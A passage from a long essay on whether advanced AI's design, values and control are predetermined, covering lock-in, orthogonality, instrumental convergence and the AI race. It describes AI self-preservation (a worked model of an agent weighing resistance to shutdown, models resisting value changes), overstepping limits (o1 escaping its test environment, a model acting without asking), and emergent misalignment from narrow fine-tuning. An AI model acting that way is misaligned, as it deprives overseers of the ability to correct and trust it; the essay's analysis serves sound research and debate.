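which can never exceed $1/h$. Gwern's example is high-speed trading. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its program becomes. In the table, the person's step takes 10 per cent of the time.

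| Speed-up of the AI's share | Whole job, person kept | Whole job, AI does every step equally fast | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,000 times | 101 times |

The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person, and Gwern thinks firms may do so even when the AI does some of the person's work worse. Something like this happened in "advanced chess", in which players may consult programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, decided more and more games, and people now do little except prepare opening moves. But chess is a favourable case for the argument,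 because its rules never change and a lost game harms nobody.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to look at. Suppose a system must find the point on a line where the answer changes from no to yes. It needs roughly 1,000 random examples to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line, but only about ten if it can choose each example, because it can then halve the remaining interval every time. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

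This second argument covers less than it seems to. Many of the choices on Gwern's list are internal to the system, such as which part of a picture to examine or which examples to train on next. A system could make all of these internal choices and still leave every decision in the outside world to a person. AlphaGo, for example, learned to play from simulated boards. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. But the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it leaves out the harm the agent might do while learning. Gwern acknowledges that law or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, though the pressure to use them would remain.

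Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it, doubt that developers can choose whether a very capable system is a tool or an agent. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. If they are right, a company that set out to build a very capable tool might end up with an agent. The example shows that a system trained in the usual way can take initiative, but not that every way of training would have the same effect.

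### The bitter lesson

A firm that agrees agents will win may still not know how to build one. The best-known argument about design is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject.

He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Building human knowledge into a program helps immediately, but the benefit levels off, and the added complexity tends to make extra computation harder to use. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to teach computers how people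 understand chess. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton chose these cases himself, and in all of them researchers could easily measure success. Even if the lesson holds everywhere, it fixes only the broad type of method. He names two types that keep improving with more computation, search and learning. The 1997 chess program searched a great deal and learned very little, while a basic language model learns from a vast amount of text and doesn't search. Both fit the lesson, although they have little else in common.

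Sutton isn't sure that the bitter lesson favours language models. In the podcast episode *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel told him that people use his essay to justify making them ever larger. Sutton answered that the models do use massive computation, but also build in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

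Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said that they could in principle, but that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers became too attached to it. Frontier developers have since done roughly what Patel described, using pretraining first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Their success in mathematics doesn't settle the dispute, because Sutton thinks mathematics is unlike the physical world, whose behaviour a system has to discover by trying things. Sutton and Patel can therefore both accept the bitter lesson and still predict different designs.

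### Powerful AI without a general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a collection of many services that each do a bounded task. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the reasoning. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Once AI can develop any new service that people ask for, the services together are generally intelligent, even if no single one is. An agent is then one product among others. Pablo (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the idea, calls agency an "optional capability".

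Drexler described his framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so we can ask how well it predicted events. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had expected. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed, and thought the trend was towards one huge system that acts as a unit, since GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's report suggested. Both are partly right. AI companies do automate their own research piece by piece, as Drexler foresaw. But they sell one general model for nearly every purpose, and customers can give that model a goal and let it act.

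*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would devise theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of possible answers to a question. The system would have no goals of its own. Scientists could use it to plan research, and companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

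Bengio set up a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about \$30 million from donors. Four American companies planned \$725 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 24,000 times as much. The sums pay for different things, but if Scientist AI remains far behind the frontier, the reason could be its budget rather than its design. Firms could adopt the guardrail more easily than the rest of the proposal, but it is meant for firms that keep using agents.

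Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would restrict a combination of properties instead of prescribing a design. He wants developers to avoid building AGI, which he defines as a system with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence all at once. He thinks today's systems may be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a limited range, and he wants developers to keep building these. Of the three proposals, this one has the most working examples, because it describes much of the AI that people already use. But the industry hasn't agreed to stop there, and Aguirre notes that large companies informally named 2025 "the year of the agent".

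He would cap the computing power that goes into AI, and would make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine the three properties. Liability acts directly on the economic pressure that Gwern describes. Suppose a firm saves $w$ on each task by dropping the human check, and that this adds a probability $p$ of an error that costs the firm $L$. The firm gains by dropping the check if

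$$w>pL$$

If the check costs \$20 and catches one serious error in every 1,000 tasks, the firm should keep it when an error costs more than \$20,000. Strict liability raises $L$, so it gives the firm more reason to keep the human check. But as the AI improves, $p$ falls. At one error in 100,000 tasks, the firm would drop the check unless an error cost more than \$2 million. Liability alone would therefore favour tools only temporarily, unless the possible harm were enormous, whereas a legal cap would not weaken as the AI improved.

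### Ideas that suit the chips

Designs also succeed for reasons that have little to do with their merits. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses that term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software. Her main example is neural networks, which nearly all of today's AI depends on. Researchers had invented most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept them as promising. Ordinary processors were poorly suited to neural networks because they handle instructions one after another, while a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time.

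Engineers designed graphics chips for video games and animation, but in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks. Hooker calls this a fluke. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Symbolic AI, which gives a computer facts and logical rules instead of letting it learn, had dominated research until the mid-1980s, helped by programming languages that suited logic.

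Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse. When she wrote, designing a new chip cost \$30–80 million and took two to three years, and a chip is worth making only if demand for it will last more than three years. Chip companies therefore design for methods that already have a market. Capsule networks, a type of vision system meant to recognise objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips the rest of the field used.

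Hooker's history is better evidence that hardware can delay good ideas than that it can defeat them permanently, because neural networks eventually succeeded. Good ideas that lost permanently would leave little record of how good they were, and Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But the history does weaken the inference from the bitter lesson to any one design, because a method can only exploit the kind of cheap computation that chips happen to supply.

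The dominant design today is the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 and used in GPT-4. Its attention mechanism lets every word in a text draw on every other word, and it does this in parallel, which suits graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers may lead the field to neglect designs that would be better in the long run. Its example is text diffusion, where a model drafts a whole passage at once and refines it, instead of writing one word after another. The contrast is slightly loose, because most text-diffusion models also use a transformer.

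### A model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance can give one technology the whole market. Here is his model with small numbers. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half of all buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody can predict which kind will come next. A buyer gets 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier buyer of the one chosen, because technologies improve with use. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already chosen A and B, a buyer who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

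$$8+n_A>10+n_B$$

Once A leads by three, every buyer chooses A, and its lead only grows. At a lead of two, a buyer who prefers B is indifferent, and we can suppose that personal preference decides. The same holds when B leads.

Until then, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. One side is certain to lead by three eventually, and each side is equally likely to win. Lock-in takes $3^2=9$ buyers on average. It has a one in four chance of happening with the first three buyers and a 94 per cent chance of happening by the 21st.

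Small accidents early on matter a great deal. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a general formula for the chance that A wins, which for these numbers is $(3+x)/6$ when A leads by $x$ buyers. If the first buyer happens to choose A, A's chance rises from a half to two-thirds, and if the second does too, it rises to five-sixths. So some technology is certain to take over this market, but which one is open at the start. Someone who arrived later and saw everyone using A might easily conclude that A had been bound to win.

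The speed of lock-in depends on how strongly use improves a technology. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a version of Arthur's table in which the payoff rises by 1 for every ten buyers. One technology then needs a lead of 21 buyers to lock in, which takes an average of 441 buyers. Puffert also describes a case in which the worse technology is certain to win. For all buyers, A's payoff starts at 10 and B's at 4, but B improves three times as fast with use. Every buyer picks A, and after 90 purchases its payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31.

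The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can foresee such traps, so B's owner could sell it cheaply at first and recover the losses later. Puffert replies that nobody knows the later payoffs of new technologies. In AI, the largest companies can afford to lose money on a promising design for years, as Liebowitz and Margolis's argument requires. But nobody knows how well an untried design would work after another hundredfold increase in computing.

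Lock-in also doesn't always happen. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which uses an earlier version of the model, found that rivals can share a market if the benefits of wider use run out. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine coexisted into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. AI designs might coexist in a similar way, with one used for quick answers, for example, and another for very long documents.

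Arthur's buyers also choose between fixed, separate products, whereas AI engineers can combine designs. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation that attention requires, but only doubles it for methods that keep a running summary of the text. Since 2025, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba have released hybrids, in which most layers use a running-summary method and a minority keep full attention. The transformer may therefore be becoming the market standard while gradually changing into a different design.

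### Do different systems end up alike?

The choice between AI designs would matter less if they all learned the same things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that this is happening, and that models are approaching a single description of the world. A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, so researchers can compare models by checking which items each one represents as similar. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models agreed more with each other, and that better language models agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images. However, the best match between language and vision scored only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is a lot.

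Later tests have given mixed support. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated the lists of numbers that one text model uses to represent text into another model's, without any matching examples. This would be impossible if the two models had organised language in unrelated ways. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the usual measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to place the same items close together.

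This is some evidence that capable systems will represent the world in partly similar ways. It is weak evidence of independent convergence, because the models learned from overlapping collections of internet data, much as Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus. It also doesn't suggest that AI must use transformers, because if networks with different designs come to represent the world in similar ways, the design is probably not what produces the similarity. None of these tests measures autonomy, since a tool and an agent could share the same representations.

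### How to tell whether competition selects one design

The near-universal use of transformers doesn't show that competition had to select them, because Arthur's model would produce the same uniformity by luck. A better test is to compare different designs when each has comparable money, data and suitable chips. If they reach similar performance at similar cost, the winner depends on history and choice. If well-funded rival designs keep falling further behind as they are scaled up, competition is probably selecting one form.

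Small experiments suggest that rival designs can compete with conventional ones. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) reported that its text-diffusion model, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, was competitive with a conventional Meta model of the same size. But frontier models are far larger, and nobody has published a comparison at that scale with equal budgets. Leading developers also reveal little about their newest designs, so outsiders can't tell how far those have moved from the transformer of 2017.

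For autonomy, the comparison would be between people with good tools and agents working alone on the same tasks, counting the cost of accidents. If agents were only a few per cent cheaper, law and custom could determine which to use. If they were a hundred times cheaper, as in the last row of the table on Amdahl's law, a country that insisted on tools would pay heavily unless its competitors did the same.

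## Are the values of advanced AI fixed in advance?

Two agents with the same design and the same freedom to act can still pursue different goals, so the claim about form also covers values. Here, a system's values are the outcomes it reliably favours when it has a choice, whether or not it feels anything. The values of advanced AI are fixed in advance if they would turn out much the same whatever its developers did.

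Optimists expect any sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at good values. Bostrom thinks a system's intelligence does not determine its values. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with current methods would have values that lead it to wipe out humanity.

### Does intelligence bring good values?

The optimistic argument is that if there are moral truths, as there are mathematical ones, a superintelligence would discover them, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them. Bostrom replies in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on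 the island of Boracay.

He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's argument can hold even if moral truths exist. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a system could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths or be moved by them. This reply depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, and an optimist may object that a system able to do most intellectual work would have to reason well about ethics too. But people often reason well about ethics without acting on their conclusions, and a system could do the same.

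In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. If he is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good values. This doesn't make bad values likely, because the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Other factors, such as training data or commercial pressure, might still push every advanced system towards the same values.

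### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often seek the same means. He lists five such means and, for each, gives reasons why an agent might not want it.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to exist | The agent can go on working towards its goal | Software can copy itself, so one particular copy may not matter |
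| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will pursue what it wants now | It may change its goals so that others will trust its promises |
| Thinking better | It makes better decisions | It may have reliable advisers, or gain too little to justify the cost |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Developing the technology may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | It can build, compute and protect more | Competitors may already have taken them |

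A simple model shows why the final goal hardly matters. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent's goal is achieved if the agent keeps running, and $q$ the chance if someone switches it off. Suppose it can raise its chance of staying on by $s$, at a cost $c$, measured as a lost chance of success. Doing so serves its goal if

$$s(p-q)>c$$

An agent's goal affects the result only through $p$ and $q$. For an agent that calculates digits of pi and for one that cures diseases, $p$ will usually be well above $q$, so both have a reason to avoid being switched off. If $p$ is 0.9, $q$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.5, either agent should accept any loss below 0.4 to stay on.

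An objection follows from the same inequality. If an agent's main goal is to let its operators switch it off whenever they like, resisting them would defeat that goal, so $p$ is no higher than $q$ and the agent has no reason to resist. The argument also applies only to agents with goals about the future, which a tool that only answers questions may not have.

Modest goals give less protection than they seem to. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. If checking carried no penalty, the agent could go on checking its work for ever after making them, and acquire resources to do so. But a small penalty would be enough to stop it. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded, each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt, and each carries a penalty equivalent to 0.1 percentage points of success. The first check is worthwhile because it gains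 0.9 points, but the second gains only 0.09, so the agent stops after one.

Instrumental convergence therefore makes part of AI's form predictable. If people build very capable agents with long-term goals, many of them will have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources, though something in their goals or situation may outweigh those reasons. Bostrom warns that this isn't enough to predict their particular actions. We also can't infer from it what they would use the resources for.

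### The condition in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is narrower than its title, which sounds like a claim about every possible superintelligence. As Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes it, the thesis concerns a superintelligence that someone builds "using anything remotely like current techniques". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" in the book, meaning what happens unless people act differently.

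Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the training tasks, but nobody chooses the goals behind this behaviour or can yet read them off the numbers. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Natural selection, for example, favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants now make sweeteners that contain almost no energy. If a superintelligence's goals differ from its makers' in a similar way, the difference could be fatal because of instrumental convergence, since the system would have reason to take resources that people need and to prevent people from interfering.

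Orthogonality is a premise of this argument, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't also hold that any advanced AI must be hostile. They think an advanced AI could have friendly goals, but that nobody knows how to instil them. A person could accept their claim that building superintelligence with methods like today's would lead to extinction, and still expect humanity to survive. For example, if the chance that someone builds superintelligence is 0.8, the chance that they use methods like today's is 0.5, and the chance of extinction in that case is 0.95, then the chance of extinction by this route is 0.38. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop work on superintelligence, which would make no sense if they thought extinction was unavoidable.

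A review in Lawfare calls the conditional claim unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. If weaker systems fail in visible ways before then, developers may change their techniques, and the claim would no longer apply. According to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, Barnett and colleagues titled their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The title is a little unfair, since evidence about how goals form in training does bear on the argument, though nobody can test it directly on a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

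### Whose outlook do models have?

If intelligence alone determined values, equally capable models from different companies should have similar values. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 language models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They used this indirect method because models give unstable answers when asked for their opinions.

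American models prompted in English gave more positive answers about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, and less positive answers about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Answers also differed between models from the same country. Google's model was more positive about figures associated with equality and environmental protection, and xAI's about figures associated with national sovereignty. The answers from Alibaba's model had a more international outlook than those from Baidu's.

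These differences are good evidence that models' political values aren't fixed, but weaker evidence that their makers chose those values. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, so some of the variation probably comes from the text available in each language. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes. The method may also measure a model's prediction of what a typical description looks like. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found significant limitations in a related approach, giving models surveys designed to measure human cultural values.

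### Do values converge as models grow?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to changes in world poverty. They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a single scale. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To compare $x$ with another outcome $y$, they divide the difference between the averages by the combined spread:

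$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

The chance that the model picks $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks $x$ 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted the scale better, and their preferences were more consistent. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. The scales of different models also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping data. If they are right, a developer who used very different data might get a model with different values.

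Some of the shared values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The evidence for instrumental convergence was mixed. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as the thesis predicts, but also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

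Later work supports the finding of coherence but casts doubt on what it means. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated a smaller version of the test with five models and 50 outcomes. The models made choices both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes the largest implied exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

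When writing a school essay, one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. In a video script it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts for none. This makes it hard to say what Claude "really" values. It also counts against the idea that values become more stable as models improve, because Claude was the most sensitive to context of the five models and the smallest model was the least. Trhlik and colleagues can't say whether the preferences themselves change or the model is predicting what its readers expect.

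Stated preferences may also have little influence on behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference scales to seven models. The scales predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between the scales and what the models did. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

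*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences, and some preferences were common to all the models. For example, all 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions rated 310 points lower on the scale used for chess players, so a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven. Probably no developer wanted this. The models agreed less about work. The typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for types of question, but 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks from different industries.

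Models seem to converge on views that their training text almost uniformly supports, such as that saving a life is better than receiving money. They diverge more on politics and exact trade-offs, and from one setting to another. As with the light bulb, a broad description of AI's values is more likely to hold than a detailed one, and most disputes about what AI should value concern the details.

### How a little training can change a model's values

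In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples contained computer code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The resulting model produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions. This behavior didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the flaws alone did not cause it.

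This is called emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists other kinds of narrow training that produce it, including training on wrong medical advice and on examples of models cheating on their tasks. A leading explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthens a villainous one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to such a character. A small amount of further training on harmless data could reverse the effect.

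In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four models whose internal workings are public. Strengthening one pattern made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting the patterns brought a misaligned model back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

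Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model types and sizes, but its cause contested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only two of 12 public models. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. Larger models were more susceptible, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on seemingly minor features of the training data.

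Even the sceptics' results count against the view that intelligence determines values. Fine-tuning leaves a model with roughly the same knowledge, including everything it has read about ethics, but can make it behave much worse. The experiments also give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the developers trained one behaviour and got another that nobody had asked for. But if bad behaviour spreads from one area to others, good behaviour may too, and researchers have so far been able to detect and undo the harmful change. Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics disagree about whether researchers could do so with a system cleverer than themselves.

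### How developers choose values now

Pretraining exposes a model to the outlooks of millions of people who disagree with each other. Developers then bring out the character they want by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning to reward answers that people, or other models, judge to be better. Some developers publish the standard they are aiming for. OpenAI's Model Spec explains, among other things, whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, which it also uses in training. Companies can rewrite these documents, which is the clearest evidence that someone is choosing the values, though whether the right people are choosing is a question about control.

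The training works, but imperfectly. Wang and colleagues found that models chose questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those with a high risk of harm, as their developers intend. The aversion to unwelcome truths shows where the training falls short. Anthropic includes similar tests in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five features of tasks, including how harmful, difficult and urgent they are. Trhlik and colleagues report that in the tests for the Mythos card, from April 2026, preferences shifted substantially depending on who was asking and how.

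These tests measure what a model tends to choose, not how often it obeys its specification. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes acted without asking the user, is more direct evidence that a leading developer can still fail to make a model behave as intended. Models also need to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. If a model breaks its rules in one action out of 1,000, a person who checks each answer may hardly notice. An agent that takes 1,000 actions unsupervised has only a 37 per cent chance of breaking no rules.

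### Would competition choose the values anyway?

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that even if every developer could instil whatever values it liked, competition might decide which systems survive. Natural selection can act on any population, with or without genes, whose members differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build new models from successful old ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, argues that selection will often favour "selfish" traits, which expand AIs' influence at people's expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending harm, for example by helping engineers build cleverer but less understandable successors, so that people lose some control over AI.

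A small model shows how strong the effect could be. Let $x_0$ be the share of the market that selfish systems hold at the start, and $r$ the factor by which they grow each year relative to the others. After $t$ years their share $x_t$ satisfies

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,r^t$$

If they start with 1 per cent of the market and $r$ is 1.2, they hold half of it after about 25 years, even if no buyer or developer wants that. If $r$ is 2, this takes less than seven years.

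But $r$ depends on the environment, which includes buyers and regulators. If fines and lost customers cut the selfish systems' relative growth by a quarter, $r$ falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and their share shrinks. Selection turned wolves into dogs because people chose which animals to feed and breed. Developers have more control than breeders, since they can retrain a model within months instead of waiting for a useful variation to appear. If one system had no rivals, there would be no population for selection to act on.

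Buyers can select only for what they notice and care about. They will probably punish an agent that deletes their files, but they may reward one that flatters them, and they have little reason to avoid one that harms strangers. Regulators can act on harm to strangers if they can detect it, but their rules must cover most of the market to work. A country that accepts only well-behaved systems while its rivals profit from the others may fall behind them, as Japan had fallen behind the West militarily by the time American warships arrived in 1853.

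## Is it settled who will build and govern it?

Whoever leads in AI will have the most say in its values and in the rules it follows. Many people who build frontier models defend their work by saying that if they don't do it, someone worse will. This argument assumes that the technology is certain to arrive and that only who will control it is undecided.

### What "someone worse will" assumes

In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, "someone worse" may be a competing laboratory but is most often China. Whoever it is, the argument assumes that:

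- a rival wants to build the same thing;
- the rival is close behind;
- the rival would not hold back if the speaker did;
- the speaker's version would be safer than the rival's.

The argument also assumes, though speakers seldom say so, that building the system first would stop the rival from building one. But a company that releases a powerful model doesn't remove its competitors, so the world may get both versions.

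Suppose that building first would stop the rival. Let $a$ be the chance that the speaker's system causes a disaster, $b$ the chance that the rival's would, and $k$ the chance that the rival builds one if the speaker holds back. Building then lowers the total risk only if

$$a<kb$$

$k$ is small if the rival doesn't exist, is far behind or would also hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as disastrous as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, since that is the smaller risk. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese system to 5 per cent, it would hold back for the same reason.

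### Who is close behind?

A 2020 survey counted 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Few of those projects, however, have ever been near the frontier.

By late 2026 the leading firms were American. In September, Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Each of the three firms could therefore truthfully say that the others would carry on if it stopped.

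Chinese firms lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi claimed the top open-weight score on the same index, 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. China's overall lag on Epoch's index is also about four months. The two figures largely measure the same gap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

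The true lag may be longer, because release dates don't count the months that firms such as Anthropic hold a model back. But even with a year's lag, exclusive control would be short-lived. A laboratory can decide who uses its newest system, but once a model with the same abilities is free to download, nobody can recall it or make users keep its safeguards.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of models. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google and Amazon also design some. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments can therefore affect how far behind China is. The American government has used this power inconsistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips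 to China under certain conditions.

The size of the lead is therefore partly a policy choice, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply to both sides.

### Is the speaker's version safer?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in AI. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that democracies should develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do.

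Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead this way. They say the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. In early 2025 it moved to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who, by their account, included most of the government's AI staff.

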